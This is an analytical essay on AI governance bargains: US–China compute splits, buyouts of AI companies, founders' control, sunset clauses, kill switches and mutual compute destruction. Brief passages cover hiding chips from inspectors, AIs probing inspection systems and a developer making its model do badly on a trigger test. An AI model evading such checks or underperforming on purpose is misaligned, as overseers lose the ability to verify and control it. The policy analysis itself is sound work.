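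Open research would remove some disputes. The hope, as the subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* puts it, is that "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". If American scientists could study a Chinese method, they might find a way to test it. But the two governments could agree on every fact and still disagree about banning the method, because it might be worth much more to China than to the United States.

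An expiring veto could help here without a third party. Either government could suspend a disputed practice for, say, six months while scientists from both countries studied it. The suspension would then end unless both governments renewed it, so neither could permanently block a method just because the other had found it first. The weakness is that a truly dangerous practice would be allowed again if one government refused to renew the suspension. Keeping the suspension in place until both governments agreed to lift it would be safer, but it would give each a permanent veto over the other's progress.

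### Dividing the computing power

The two countries would still be unequal under the same ceiling on capability. If the United States had five times the computing power, it could run five times as many copies of the same model. Plan A also limits growth in the production of computing power and robots to a factor of four a year. If both countries grew at that rate, the ratio between them would stay the same.

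No way of dividing the capacity is obviously fair, and the United States and China could each defend a principle that gave it about four-fifths. Grandfathering, or keeping present shares, would by the *Blueprint*'s figures give the United States 83 per cent of the two countries' total (75 ÷ 90). Dividing it by population would give China about 80 per cent. An equal split is simpler, but Washington would have to give up a large advantage.

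The positions are reversed for robots, because China leads in making them. Washington might prefer to divide computing power by existing capacity and robots by some other rule, while Beijing would prefer the opposite. They could trade one advantage for the other, although the two would be hard to compare.

The United States and China could also start from their present shares of computing power and move towards an equal split by an agreed date. The American advantage would then be a transition guarantee that expires on that date. Reducing the American share from 83 to 50 per cent over ten years would shift 3.3 percentage points a year, and Powell's work suggests that such slow changes are less likely to break a deal than one large transfer. Beijing would still have to believe that Washington would make the later transfers.

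### China's place

Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that the United States would not accept China's inclusion. China could apply to join later, but members holding two-thirds of the votes could exclude it. If admitted, it could buy shares but would have no say under the founders' rule. Even if it bought all 23 points on sale, it could not block a major decision alone, since that takes more than a third of the votes.

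A large Chinese purchase could also worry the smaller founders. With 23 points, China could more than cover the 14.7 points Washington needs for a two-thirds vote. If the treaty still lacked the founders' rule, the two largest powers could amend it over the objections of every other founder.

Membership would bring China a substantial benefit, the right to buy advanced chips, which Washington now restricts. But China would have to stop independent frontier training and accept an American voting majority over AI that might decide its security. If it stayed outside in good standing, the members would promise to respect its sovereignty, but it would have no vote to enforce that promise. Salib's prediction that Beijing will refuse permanent second place applies directly to these terms, because the draft does not promise China a higher rank in the definitive treaty.

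Plan A treats China as an equal partner in setting the rules. It argues that Beijing would accept because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The LessWrong critic is less sure, because an American lead of about eight months may not last, and China may not see that lead as a mortal danger when it is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. The author who replied agreed that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but said that the United States would then have more. The best time for a deal may therefore be when neither government is confident of winning.

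MIRI's halt would also suit Beijing better than Forethought's project, because it would stop the United States from moving further ahead. Washington would find both the halt and Plan A harder to accept for the same reason. Forethought's interim treaty could narrow the difference by promising China a founder's vote by a fixed date if China allowed inspections and kept to the training limit. Washington would keep its majority until then.

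## Could compensation or shares win the companies' consent?

A licence or a contract would keep an AI company in business, but it would not repay investors who bought its shares expecting it to build superintelligence. The companies have not publicly asked for money in return for slowing down, but their shareholders might. A government that took over a company could also owe its shareholders compensation by law.

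### Four ways to pay

In a negotiated buyout, a government offers to buy a company outright or to pay its owners to give up frontier work. Taxpayers fund the deal, and the owners can refuse. If the deal requires every frontier company to agree, each gains by agreeing last and demanding the most.

Compulsory purchase avoids that standoff because the government takes the company and a court sets the price if the two sides disagree. Taxpayers still pay, and the government gets the chips, buildings and model weights but cannot make the researchers stay.

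Grandfathered quotas cost taxpayers little. A government caps something, such as the computing power that companies may use for training, and hands out free permits in proportion to past use. A company with more permits than it wants can sell the rest. Newcomers have to buy the permits that incumbents got free, and customers pay if the cap raises prices. In 1990 Congress set up such a scheme for sulphur dioxide from power stations, and most of the permits went free to existing plants according to how much fuel they had burned. One of Plan A's authors says the plan also includes several cap-and-trade schemes, in the discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic who works at an AI company.

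Quotas suit a limit on AI training better than a pause, because a permit to train is worth nothing when nobody may train. They can also be expensive to end. American tobacco growers received quotas in the 1930s, and when Congress abolished them in 2004, it made cigarette companies pay the quota holders about $10 billion over ten years.

A company could instead transfer its models and staff to a joint project in return for shares. The project's future profits would cover the cost of compensation, leaving less for everyone else who might have had a claim on them. Under Forethought's Intelsat-style plan, companies would buy non-voting shares, but a government could also give them the shares as payment.

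### When American law requires payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts normally award the fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time. They ignore any extra value the property has only to its owner.

The US government would therefore have to pay for a company's data centres or models if it seized them. It would also need legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authorisation from Congress.

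A government that only limited what a company could do would probably owe it nothing. After Kansas banned the making of alcohol in 1881, Peter Mugler's brewery fell in value from $10,000 to $2,500. The Supreme Court held in 1887 that the state did not have to compensate Mugler, because stopping a harmful use of property is different from taking it. Modern courts usually weigh a rule's economic effect, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. An AI company under a pause could still sell its existing models, and it would struggle to argue that it never expected regulation if it had warned of catastrophe in its own prospectus.

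Plan A's compulsory publication of research is a harder case. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the chemical company Monsanto's trade secrets were property, and that the government could owe compensation for revealing secrets it had promised to keep. But Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose them. Congress might therefore make publication a condition of a licence to train frontier models, though the companies would challenge this in court.

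Under American law, the government would thus owe companies little for a pause but a lot for a takeover. Paying them to accept limits would mostly be a political choice, which a government might make to avoid years of lawsuits and lobbying. Britain made that choice in 1833, when it voted to compensate slave owners for abolition.

### Britain's payment to slave owners

Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833 and granted the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. The owners had no just claim to the people they held, and AI companies own nothing comparable. The case is still useful because it is one of the largest buyouts of an established industry and gave the owners temporary protection as well as money.

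The government had first proposed a £15 million loan and twelve years of "apprenticeship". The owners' allies turned the loan into a larger grant, while abolitionists got the apprenticeship shortened. From 1 August 1834, formerly enslaved people aged six and over had to work for their old owners without pay for up to 45 hours a week, until 1840 for field workers and 1838 for everyone else. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that this labour was worth almost as much to the owners as the grant.

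The money won the planters' cooperation as well as votes in Parliament. Planters dominated the colonial assemblies, which had obstructed earlier reforms and would have to carry out this one. Under the Act, owners in a colony could collect nothing until the colony had passed adequate laws to put abolition into effect, and the assemblies passed them.

The apprenticeship ended sooner than Parliament had promised. Antigua and Bermuda skipped it. Elsewhere, reports of apprentices flogged and forced onto treadmills set off a new campaign in Britain, and under that pressure the colonial legislatures freed everyone on 1 August 1838, two years early for field workers. The owners got no extra compensation, but they kept the £20 million. An AI company that studied this case would ask for cash at the start rather than years of protection, as the theory of commitment problems also implies it should.

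The roughly 800,000 enslaved people received nothing. The Act also left slavery in place in the territories of the East India Company. The government borrowed £15 million of the compensation, and British taxpayers were paying off the debt until 2015.

### Germany's payments for closing coal plants

Germany passed a law in 2020 to end coal-fired power by 2038. It negotiated with the two main companies in lignite, the dirtiest coal, and promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion.

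The German government held auctions to close hard coal plants. Operators bid the sum they would accept to close a plant, and the government took the cheapest bids until it had retired enough capacity. The ceiling in the first auction was €165,000 per megawatt, but the average winning bid was about €66,000. The government retired 4.8 gigawatts in that auction for €317 million. One of the winners was Moorburg, a plant in Hamburg that had opened in 2015.

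Bids were low partly because waiting was risky. The ceiling fell in later rounds, and an operator that held out could eventually face an order to close without payment. Steag, a hard-coal company, asked the constitutional court for an urgent ruling against the scheme and lost.

This method would work poorly for frontier AI. Germany had many plants and did not need them all to close at once, so one operator's refusal did little harm. If three AI companies sold their right to race and the fourth refused, the fourth would have no competitors left. A government could still copy Germany's threat by announcing that a binding limit would take effect on a fixed date, whether or not the companies had accepted payment.

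Germany also paid people other than the owners. It set aside up to €40 billion for the coal regions and almost €5 billion for older workers who lost their jobs, together roughly ten times what the lignite companies were due. Hard-coal operators complained that they got worse terms than the lignite companies, and people whose villages had already been cleared for mines got nothing new from the law.

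Critics thought the lignite payments were too generous, because rising carbon prices would have closed many of the plants anyway. RWE's later conduct partly supports this view. In 2022 it agreed to leave coal in 2030, eight years early, without more compensation. But it also won permission to run two units for longer and to mine under the village of Lützerath.

### The scale of an AI buyout

OpenAI raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Anthropic went public that month and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Buying both companies at those prices would cost about $3 trillion. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so the purchase would take about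 43 per cent of a year's spending, close to the British proportion in 1833.

Other frontier developers are harder to value because they belong to companies with many different businesses. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, but that figure includes its rockets and satellites. A government that wanted only Google DeepMind would have to separate it from Google's search engine and data centres.

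Share prices are also an unsteady basis for setting compensation. Anthropic's market value reached $2.01 trillion shortly before noon on its first day of trading and had fallen by $260 billion by the close. News of a slowdown would move it much further. American courts generally disregard changes in value that the government's own project caused, so the government could not count on announcing a takeover and then paying the depressed price.

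The companies have yet to spend much of the money. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will together invest more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the figure for five large technology companies at up to $828 billion and reports that investors are worried about the spending. A slowdown would save the companies part of this money, which could reduce the compensation they would need in return for their consent.

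### A worked price

Suppose four companies are racing for a prize worth $10 trillion, and each has a 25 per cent chance of winning it. There is a 20 per cent risk that the winner loses the prize to a disaster or a government seizure. Each company must also spend $1 trillion to stay in the race. Racing is then worth $1 trillion to each of them:

0.25 × 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 1

If binding limits would leave each company's business worth $0.7 trillion, each would need another $0.3 trillion to be no worse off. Compensating them all would cost $1.2 trillion, or about 4 per cent of one year's US economic output.

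That price assumes the companies judge their chances correctly. Founders and investors tend to rate their own company's chances higher than outsiders do, so the four estimates may add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Each company's estimate of its own chance | Sum of the four estimates | Value of racing to each ($ trillion) | Payment each needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
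| 30% | 120% | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 160% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 200% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 9.2 |

Each extra percentage point of confidence adds $80 billion to what a company will demand. If each company is 50 per cent confident, the four together will demand more than the $8 trillion that the whole prize is worth after allowing for the risk of losing it. No government could sensibly pay that, so a buyout might fail even if everyone agreed on the size of the prize and the danger.

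Greater fear, by contrast, reduces the payment the companies need. If they put the risk of losing the prize at 32 per cent instead of 20, racing is worth only $0.7 trillion to each and they need no payment. Evidence that the technology is dangerous could therefore help a negotiator more than a large budget.

Delay makes the deal more expensive. Once each company has spent half of its $1 trillion, stopping saves only the other half. Racing is then worth $1.5 trillion to each company, so the payment each needs rises from $0.3 trillion to $0.8 trillion. A promise of later compensation could also tempt companies to build faster now to qualify for more.

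Shares could replace some of the cash. Suppose a joint project cost $1 trillion, because the companies no longer duplicated each other's work, and cut the risk of losing the $10 trillion prize to 10 per cent. The project would be worth $8 trillion (0.9 × 10 − 1). A company that gave up a race worth $1 trillion to it would want an eighth of the shares, so the four companies would take half and leave the rest for governments and the public. If each company believed it had a 40 per cent chance of winning alone, it would want 27.5 per cent of the shares, and the four together would want 110 per cent.

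A long delay causes the same problem. If owners value a payment next year at nine-tenths of the same payment today, as in the earlier bargaining example, a five-year halt reduces the project's present value from $8 trillion to $4.7 trillion. The four would then need about 85 per cent of the shares, even with realistic expectations. After a ten-year halt, even all the shares would not be enough. Shares can help pay for a joint project that starts soon, but they are poor compensation for the open-ended halt that MIRI wants.

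### Would a slowdown pay for itself?

The venture investor Albert Wenger thinks the companies would need no compensation. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Wenger argues that businesses are years away from making full use of existing models, so each new model adds less revenue and costs more to build. He expects that if all the companies had to slow down together, revenue would catch up with the technology and spending would fall.

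In the worked example, the four companies together expect $4 trillion from racing and $2.8 trillion under limits. Competing wastes money, but accepting limits would still leave them $1.2 trillion worse off. Wenger would be right that the slowdown pays for itself if the business under limits were worth at least $1 trillion to each company, or if staying in the race cost each of them at least $1.3 trillion instead of $1 trillion.

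Lower spending would help the companies' finances, but competition could erode the revenue that Wenger expects to catch up. A company that could not release a better model would have to compete on price with others selling something similar. Developers of cheap models with downloadable weights would also have time to close the gap.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, written by the plan's authors, states that in the short run the plan "would dramatically cut AI company profits" compared with racing, mainly because of the slowdown and the publication of research. The authors expect later profits to be much higher than under a race, because they think a race would probably kill everyone.

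The two forecasts are less contradictory than they look. Wenger would cap construction and let companies keep their secrets, whereas Plan A would also take away the advantage those secrets bring. Plan A also compares its scheme with a race that soon automates much of the economy, while Wenger compares a slowdown with a race whose returns are already shrinking. An investor who expects the explosive growth that Plan A forecasts, but does not fear extinction, is the hardest to buy out.

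A government could offer companies a more limited publication requirement in exchange for accepting the ceiling on capability, and this could replace part of a cash payment. Krier objects that compulsory disclosure would weaken the incentive to invent anything, and the authors answer that disclosure is partly meant to slow the invention of new training methods. But one of them also says that a more limited requirement would be compatible with Plan A.

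Even if Wenger is right about the labs, a slowdown in construction would reduce their suppliers' income. Nvidia, worth $3.6 trillion in November according to ABC News, would sell fewer chips, and the firms that build and lend to data centres would lose business. Wenger concedes that a slowdown would probably cause the stock market to fall, but argues that a managed fall now would be better than a worse one after companies have borrowed more. A deal that compensated only the AI developers would give their suppliers a strong reason to lobby against it. Germany's much larger payments to coal regions and workers suggest how much it may cost to address such opposition.

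### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) outlines a model that would leave AI development to one or more AGI companies, operating under the safety rules of their host country. People, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies. Bostrom describes this model as close to the present situation and offers it as an option to compare with others, without strongly committing to it.

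Shares could come in classes with one, ten or a thousand votes each. Anyone might buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy those with more votes. Founders and other key parties might hold the thousand-vote shares. Rival powers could invest too, with each country perhaps limited to 20 per cent.

Bostrom worries that a government would be tempted to seize a company that was about to make enormous profits or had become vital to national security. Wide ownership is meant to deter seizure by giving influential people at home and abroad a personal reason to defend the company. Bostrom compares the strategy to that of a multinational that builds in a country with weak courts and invites prominent local families to invest alongside it.

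Several other protections would support this one. The company could keep some data centres and copies of its models abroad, where other governments could take them if Washington broke its word. Its American data centres could also be built to run only while enough countries kept sending coded messages of approval, so that no single country could switch them off but two-thirds of the countries together might. Foreign shareholders would also have some legal protection, because they can sue in American courts under the Fifth Amendment, whereas Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute.

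Bostrom concludes that property rights may be a firmer basis for international participation than a treaty, but one of the paper's examples shows their limits. The United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, in breach of a treaty, and the Supreme Court did not uphold their claim to compensation until 1980. The Sioux have refused the money, now about $2 billion with interest, because they want the land.

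The model would probably appeal to the companies. Bostrom points out that they may prefer running their own projects to doing contract work for an international one. Anthropic's share sale has also moved the industry closer to the model, since the leading independent labs were all private when Bostrom wrote.

The model is less clearly useful for slowing AI down. The host government could still halt development until a company met its safety standards, but millions of shareholders who opposed a seizure might oppose a halt too. Data centres abroad would also be harder to control. In the worked example, protection from seizure raises the price of consent. If the protection cut the risk of losing the prize from 20 to 10 per cent, racing would be worth $1.25 trillion to each company, and the payment needed for consent would rise to $0.55 trillion unless the business under limits gained value as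 well. A government should therefore offer this protection only to companies that accept limits.

Shares would not be enough to make China stop either. Bostrom accepts that rivals would not abandon their own projects for an investment today, although it might make them hurry less. One reader adds that the model depends on reliable courts and investor rights, which China lacks. Bostrom replies that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable.

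The sharpest criticism is about who would get rich. One commenter, who says they turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objects that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who they think have made human extinction more likely. Another would accept the model only if existing owners' stakes shrank drastically. Bostrom answers that society should be reluctant to confiscate from people who invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax extreme gains, for example with an extra 10 per cent tax on incomes above $1 trillion.

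The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020 by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was meant to deal with such gains in advance. AI companies would promise to give away a large part of any profits that reached an extraordinary level, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. They would give up little by promising this while such profits seemed remote. No leading company is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI did limit its investors' returns in 2019, but it removed the limit when it restructured in 2025, which shows how easily a company can drop a voluntary limit once large profits seem likely.

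### Can money satisfy a founder who wants control?

Shareholders mostly want a return, so a high enough price should satisfy them, but some founders appear to want something else. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's founders had all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Another billion dollars would change little in their own lives, though it would give them more to donate.

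AI companies' founders have had bitter disputes over control. In 2017, when OpenAI's founders were discussing how to turn it into a company, Musk wanted to run it. Emails later released in a lawsuit show Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objecting that Musk's terms could give one person absolute control over AGI. People who think they are deciding who will control AGI will not easily accept money to let someone else decide.

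The rulers Acemoglu and Robinson describe blocked new technology because they feared losing power more than losing money, and a founder might block a buyout for the same reason. Some founders have enough votes to do so. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and American company law generally lets a controlling shareholder refuse to sell. Bostrom lists the loss of founders' control among the reasons AI companies had stayed private.

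Compulsory purchase would get around a founder's veto, but it would be the worst way to keep the founder's help, and perhaps the help of researchers who had joined because of the founder. The price would not make up for the founder's loss of control, because courts award market value, which leaves out what control is worth to the founder personally.

A negotiated offer could treat shareholders and founders differently. Shareholders would get money or shares in the successor project. For a fixed number of years, founders would keep voting control of the business that remained legal and have a seat on the body that receives inspection reports. Investors are already familiar with time-limited control, because some listed companies' special voting shares turn into ordinary ones after a set period. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American shareholders, recommends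 that this period be no more than seven years.

Researchers could receive their shares in the successor project gradually, as many AI company employees already do, and anyone who left early would lose the rest. Founders could be paid on the same schedule, with each instalment depending on a step such as admitting inspectors or handing over model weights.

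## Can a guarantee survive rapid gains in AI capability?

Founders who receive yearly instalments, or a Chinese government waiting ten years for equal computing power, would need their agreement to outlast several generations of AI. South Africa's power-sharing rules were set to last five years, and Intelsat's interim terms lasted about eight and a half. The parties to those deals could roughly foresee how power would shift, because it depended on elections in South Africa and on telephone traffic in Intelsat. AI is harder to predict and has been changing much faster.

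### How fast is AI changing?

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent took thirteen months, less than a quarter of South Africa's five years. Performance on freelance projects is only indirect evidence about the balance of power between states, but few negotiators in 2025 would have planned for such a jump.

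Forecasts differ widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, gave an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress in which AI builds better AI, would produce systems superior to any human expert before 2029. Their views may be closer than their median dates, because Kokotajlo's date is for AI research alone, which AI could automate long before everything else.

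Kokotajlo relies partly on METR's finding that the length of the coding tasks AI can finish alone has grown exponentially for years. METR's test has become too easy to show clearly whether that growth is now accelerating. He also extrapolates OpenAI's revenue, which would reach the level he expects AGI to generate by the early 2030s if it keeps growing about threefold a year. That evidence is weaker because companies rarely sustain such growth for so long.

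A five-year guarantee signed in January 2027 would run until January 2032. If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right, AI would be doing its own research for the last three of those years. If Erdil's is right, the guarantee would end eight years before full automation.

The parties' beliefs matter even if the forecasts are wrong. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) accept that American AI may never be able to overturn the balance of power, but warn that rivals who expect it to do so might still take extreme preventive action. A government that expects AGI in two years will likewise put little value on a promise whose benefits arrive in year four.

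### When the recipient outgrows the deal

An incumbent that kept some staff and computers in case others broke their promises could later use them to break its own. Plan A assumes that each government will cheat as much as it can. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that a secret project using the few chips that inspectors missed would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A gives such a project about a 10 per cent chance of developing AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

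Kokotajlo argues that anyone who fears small secret projects should fear the current race more. If a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, today's largest companies could do it in months. If progress depends heavily on computing power, the hidden project will be slow and governments can control the large ones. This is a good argument for a treaty, but it does not make one easier to enforce if a few chips are enough to build superintelligence.

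Better methods also make the same chips more useful. A model that needs a city-sized data centre today might later need only a university's computers. Astral Codex Ten argues that any deal between governments would then depend on trust, because anyone might be hiding a few machines. If a treaty lets companies or states keep some chips as insurance, it should therefore shrink the permitted reserve as methods improve. A reserve that gave reasonable protection in 2027 might be enough to build a dangerous model in 2035.

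### When the project outgrows its promises

A joint project could also become too powerful for anyone to make it keep its promises. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes how this might happen even if the AI obeys its makers. The project's board would decide what values and instructions to train into the AGI, and would probably give itself the final say over them. If an intelligence explosion followed, the project might quickly automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed, which would make it a world government in practice.

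MacAskill and Hadshar treat this as one possibility among several, because nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such an explosion would be. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates that a country that builds superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and notes that it could renege on any treaty it had signed.

A private company is less likely to get that far, because its government could watch it and take it over. A coalition of governments would be harder to restrain from outside because it would have more military force, might control the whole chip supply chain, and would face fewer potential enemies. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition because its members could restrain one another. They suppose each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to seize control of the project. If four leaders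 all had to take part, the chance that all of them wanted to would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

That figure assumes that the leaders decide independently and that none could act alone. Both assumptions are doubtful under Forethought's plan, which gives the United States 52 per cent of the equity and puts half of the computers there.

If a project could become this strong, a vote on its board would protect a company or country better than a promise from the board. A company would have no way to enforce a ten-year contract, nor could an outside country enforce a pledge to respect its sovereignty. The project could write such promises into the AI's instructions, but that would help only if the board could not change those instructions. MacAskill and Hadshar also want each country's share of the votes to stay fixed, because if votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating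 millions of digital citizens.

### What is a fixed share worth?

Rapid growth can make a generous fixed sum trivial relative to the economy. The four-company buyout in the earlier example would cost $1.2 trillion, about 4 per cent of a year's US output. Plan A's scenario limits economic growth to one doubling a year. After five such doublings, the same $1.2 trillion would be about 0.1 per cent of output.

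A guarantee set as a percentage keeps up with growth, but nobody knows what the total will be. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that this kind of uncertainty can make a deal easier to sign. In its example, the United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. If they compete, one will end up with 10,000 units and the other with 1. Both are cautious and judge gains by proportion, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000.

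Under those assumptions, a country with probability p of winning values the contest at 10,000ᵖ units. At even odds that is only 100 units, whereas an agreement to share equally would give each country 5,000. The same formula shows what happens as one country pulls ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
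| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,353 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The leader would accept an even split until its chance of winning passed about 92 per cent, but only if it were cautious. A government that only wanted as many units as possible would value an even gamble at about 5,000 units and gain nothing by sharing.

The uncertainty that makes both countries willing to sign would also disappear while the agreement was in force. Once one country learned that it could win, it could increase its holdings from 5,000 units to 10,000 by breaking the agreement. Forethought suggests more modest deals that expire or cover only certain resources. These would leave the stronger country with less to gain by cheating, but would give the weaker one less protection.

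### Choosing an end date

A sunset clause with a fixed date can take effect too early or too late. If a pause ended in 2032 and nobody had learned to control superintelligence, the race would resume with better technology. If a leading state had a veto until 2032 and AGI arrived in 2029, that state could use its veto throughout the three years when other countries most needed to restrain it.

Tying the end to AI's capabilities would avoid both problems if everyone could agree on what to measure. Forethought's draft treaty allows up to five years after AGI for a permanent settlement, but it counts an AI as AGI only if it can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. An AI that had fully automated AI research might still fail that test because it was bad at nursing, for example. The five-year countdown would then start after the most dangerous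 moment, and the other members would be negotiating with a project that might no longer need them.

An earlier trigger, such as AI doing most AI research, would leave them more leverage. But most of the evidence for it would be inside the companies. Public tests stop being useful over time, as METR's has, and a developer that stood to lose from the trigger could delay a test or deliberately make its model do badly. The US government would also press the expert committee in Forethought's draft to find that AGI had not yet arrived, because that finding would let it keep its majority for longer.

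Reversing the default would reduce that problem. The American majority could end on a set date unless the committee certified each year that AI was still below the trigger. Doubt about whether AI had reached the trigger would then shorten the majority instead of prolonging it.

Different guarantees also need different triggers. A leading state's extra votes should end before AI can make that state dominant. A company's engineers would need protection most once AI could do their jobs, so a promise to them should continue past that point.

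In Plan A's scenario, development resumes in 2040 after the main pause, but the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has found a way to make superintelligence safe. This protects against restarting too soon, but investors and second-placed governments would be waiting for a condition that might never be met.

### Paying early

Early payment makes an incumbent less dependent on promises, but it has to consist of something that already exists. Forethought points out that escrow, in which a third party holds money until the terms of a deal are met, cannot hold wealth that doesn't exist yet. It is also unclear whether courts would enforce contracts over future windfalls. A company could accept cash or existing shares, and a government could accept chips or knowledge.

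Most of what Plan A offers China is knowledge. American companies would publish their training methods, and in return the deal would preserve some of the American lead in computing power. Kokotajlo calls publishing the methods a serious concession, but he adds that it may be smaller than it looks because he assumes Chinese intelligence services already obtain much of this information.

China would keep the knowledge even if the deal collapsed, which makes the offer very credible but potentially very damaging to the United States. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries that China would have the best algorithms and probably the best chip technology after a failed deal, and could then use its greater industrial strength to win the race.

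A reversible first concession would be less risky. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same, because China would then take the request more seriously. He suggests requiring companies to devote 80 per cent of their computing power to serving customers and 20 per cent to research and training, down from what he estimates may be about half now. He tentatively guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. China might catch up a little, but he thinks the rule would slow Chinese companies too, since they copy so much from American ones. If China did not respond, the United States could lift the rule, whereas it could never take back published research.

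### Kill switches and divided weights

Forethought's draft would give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres, to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI. The draft does not specify whether one leader could use the switches alone. If one leader could, any founder could threaten to halt the project to win an unrelated dispute. If several leaders had to agree, the United States would only need to win over enough of them to prevent a shutdown.

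Plan A instead calls for chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. A country that blocked the code in order to cheat would shut down its own chips. Davidson warns, though, that a government might secretly disable the mechanism beforehand. It might also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection system, so he proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse to help with such work. Engineers would therefore have to design the mechanism to withstand attackers more capable than any they could test it against.

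Forethought's divided key would not protect running copies of a model, but a narrow data connection would make them harder to steal. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would limit the connection so much that copying the weights out over the network would take decades.

But neither measure protects the training method. A member that knew how the project had trained its model and had enough chips could train another. Dividing the weights would delay such a member by roughly the length of a training run, which might be long enough for the others to respond if they noticed in time.

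### The threat to destroy computing power

Plan A calls its last resort mutually assured compute destruction. Besides installing the coded switches, the United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal broke down, each could destroy the other's new data centres without bombing the other's home territory. Both would then return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

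The plan needs something like this because it holds back better algorithms while the stock of chips keeps growing. Davidson compares the growing stock to dry tinder. Plan A's authors estimate that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the explosion would have taken a year in 2030, a later breakdown would look like this:

| Year the deal breaks down | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time it takes |
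|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100× | 25× | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000× | About 600× | Less than a day |

An agreement that failed in 2033 could therefore leave governments two weeks to react instead of a year. To prevent that, they would have to detect cheating almost immediately and be willing and able to destroy the cheater's data centres before it could copy its models elsewhere.

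Davidson most doubts that countries would be willing to punish a cheat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking first. Under Plan A, the same fear could stop a country from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy the punisher's data centres in return. The punisher would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By then, those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

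China would have an extra reason to hesitate before carrying out the threat. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 20 per cent, but the reserves that would survive a breakdown are split 80 to 8 in America's favour. Carrying out the threat would therefore increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one. China might also worry that Washington would trigger the destruction deliberately, although the United States would lose most of its own computing power too.

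Kokotajlo answers that the cost is intentional, because governments should not be able to use the threat in a quarrel over tariffs. He concedes that someone might doubt the threat and defy it. For example, a new American president might believe companies that claimed to have found a safe path to superintelligence, while other governments were worried, but not enough to wreck their own economies. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than today's race, since the world would have had several more years to prepare and the danger would presumably look fairly small. But governments might misjudge the danger. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators mistakenly approve a dangerous AI, and next most likely because the deal breaks down.

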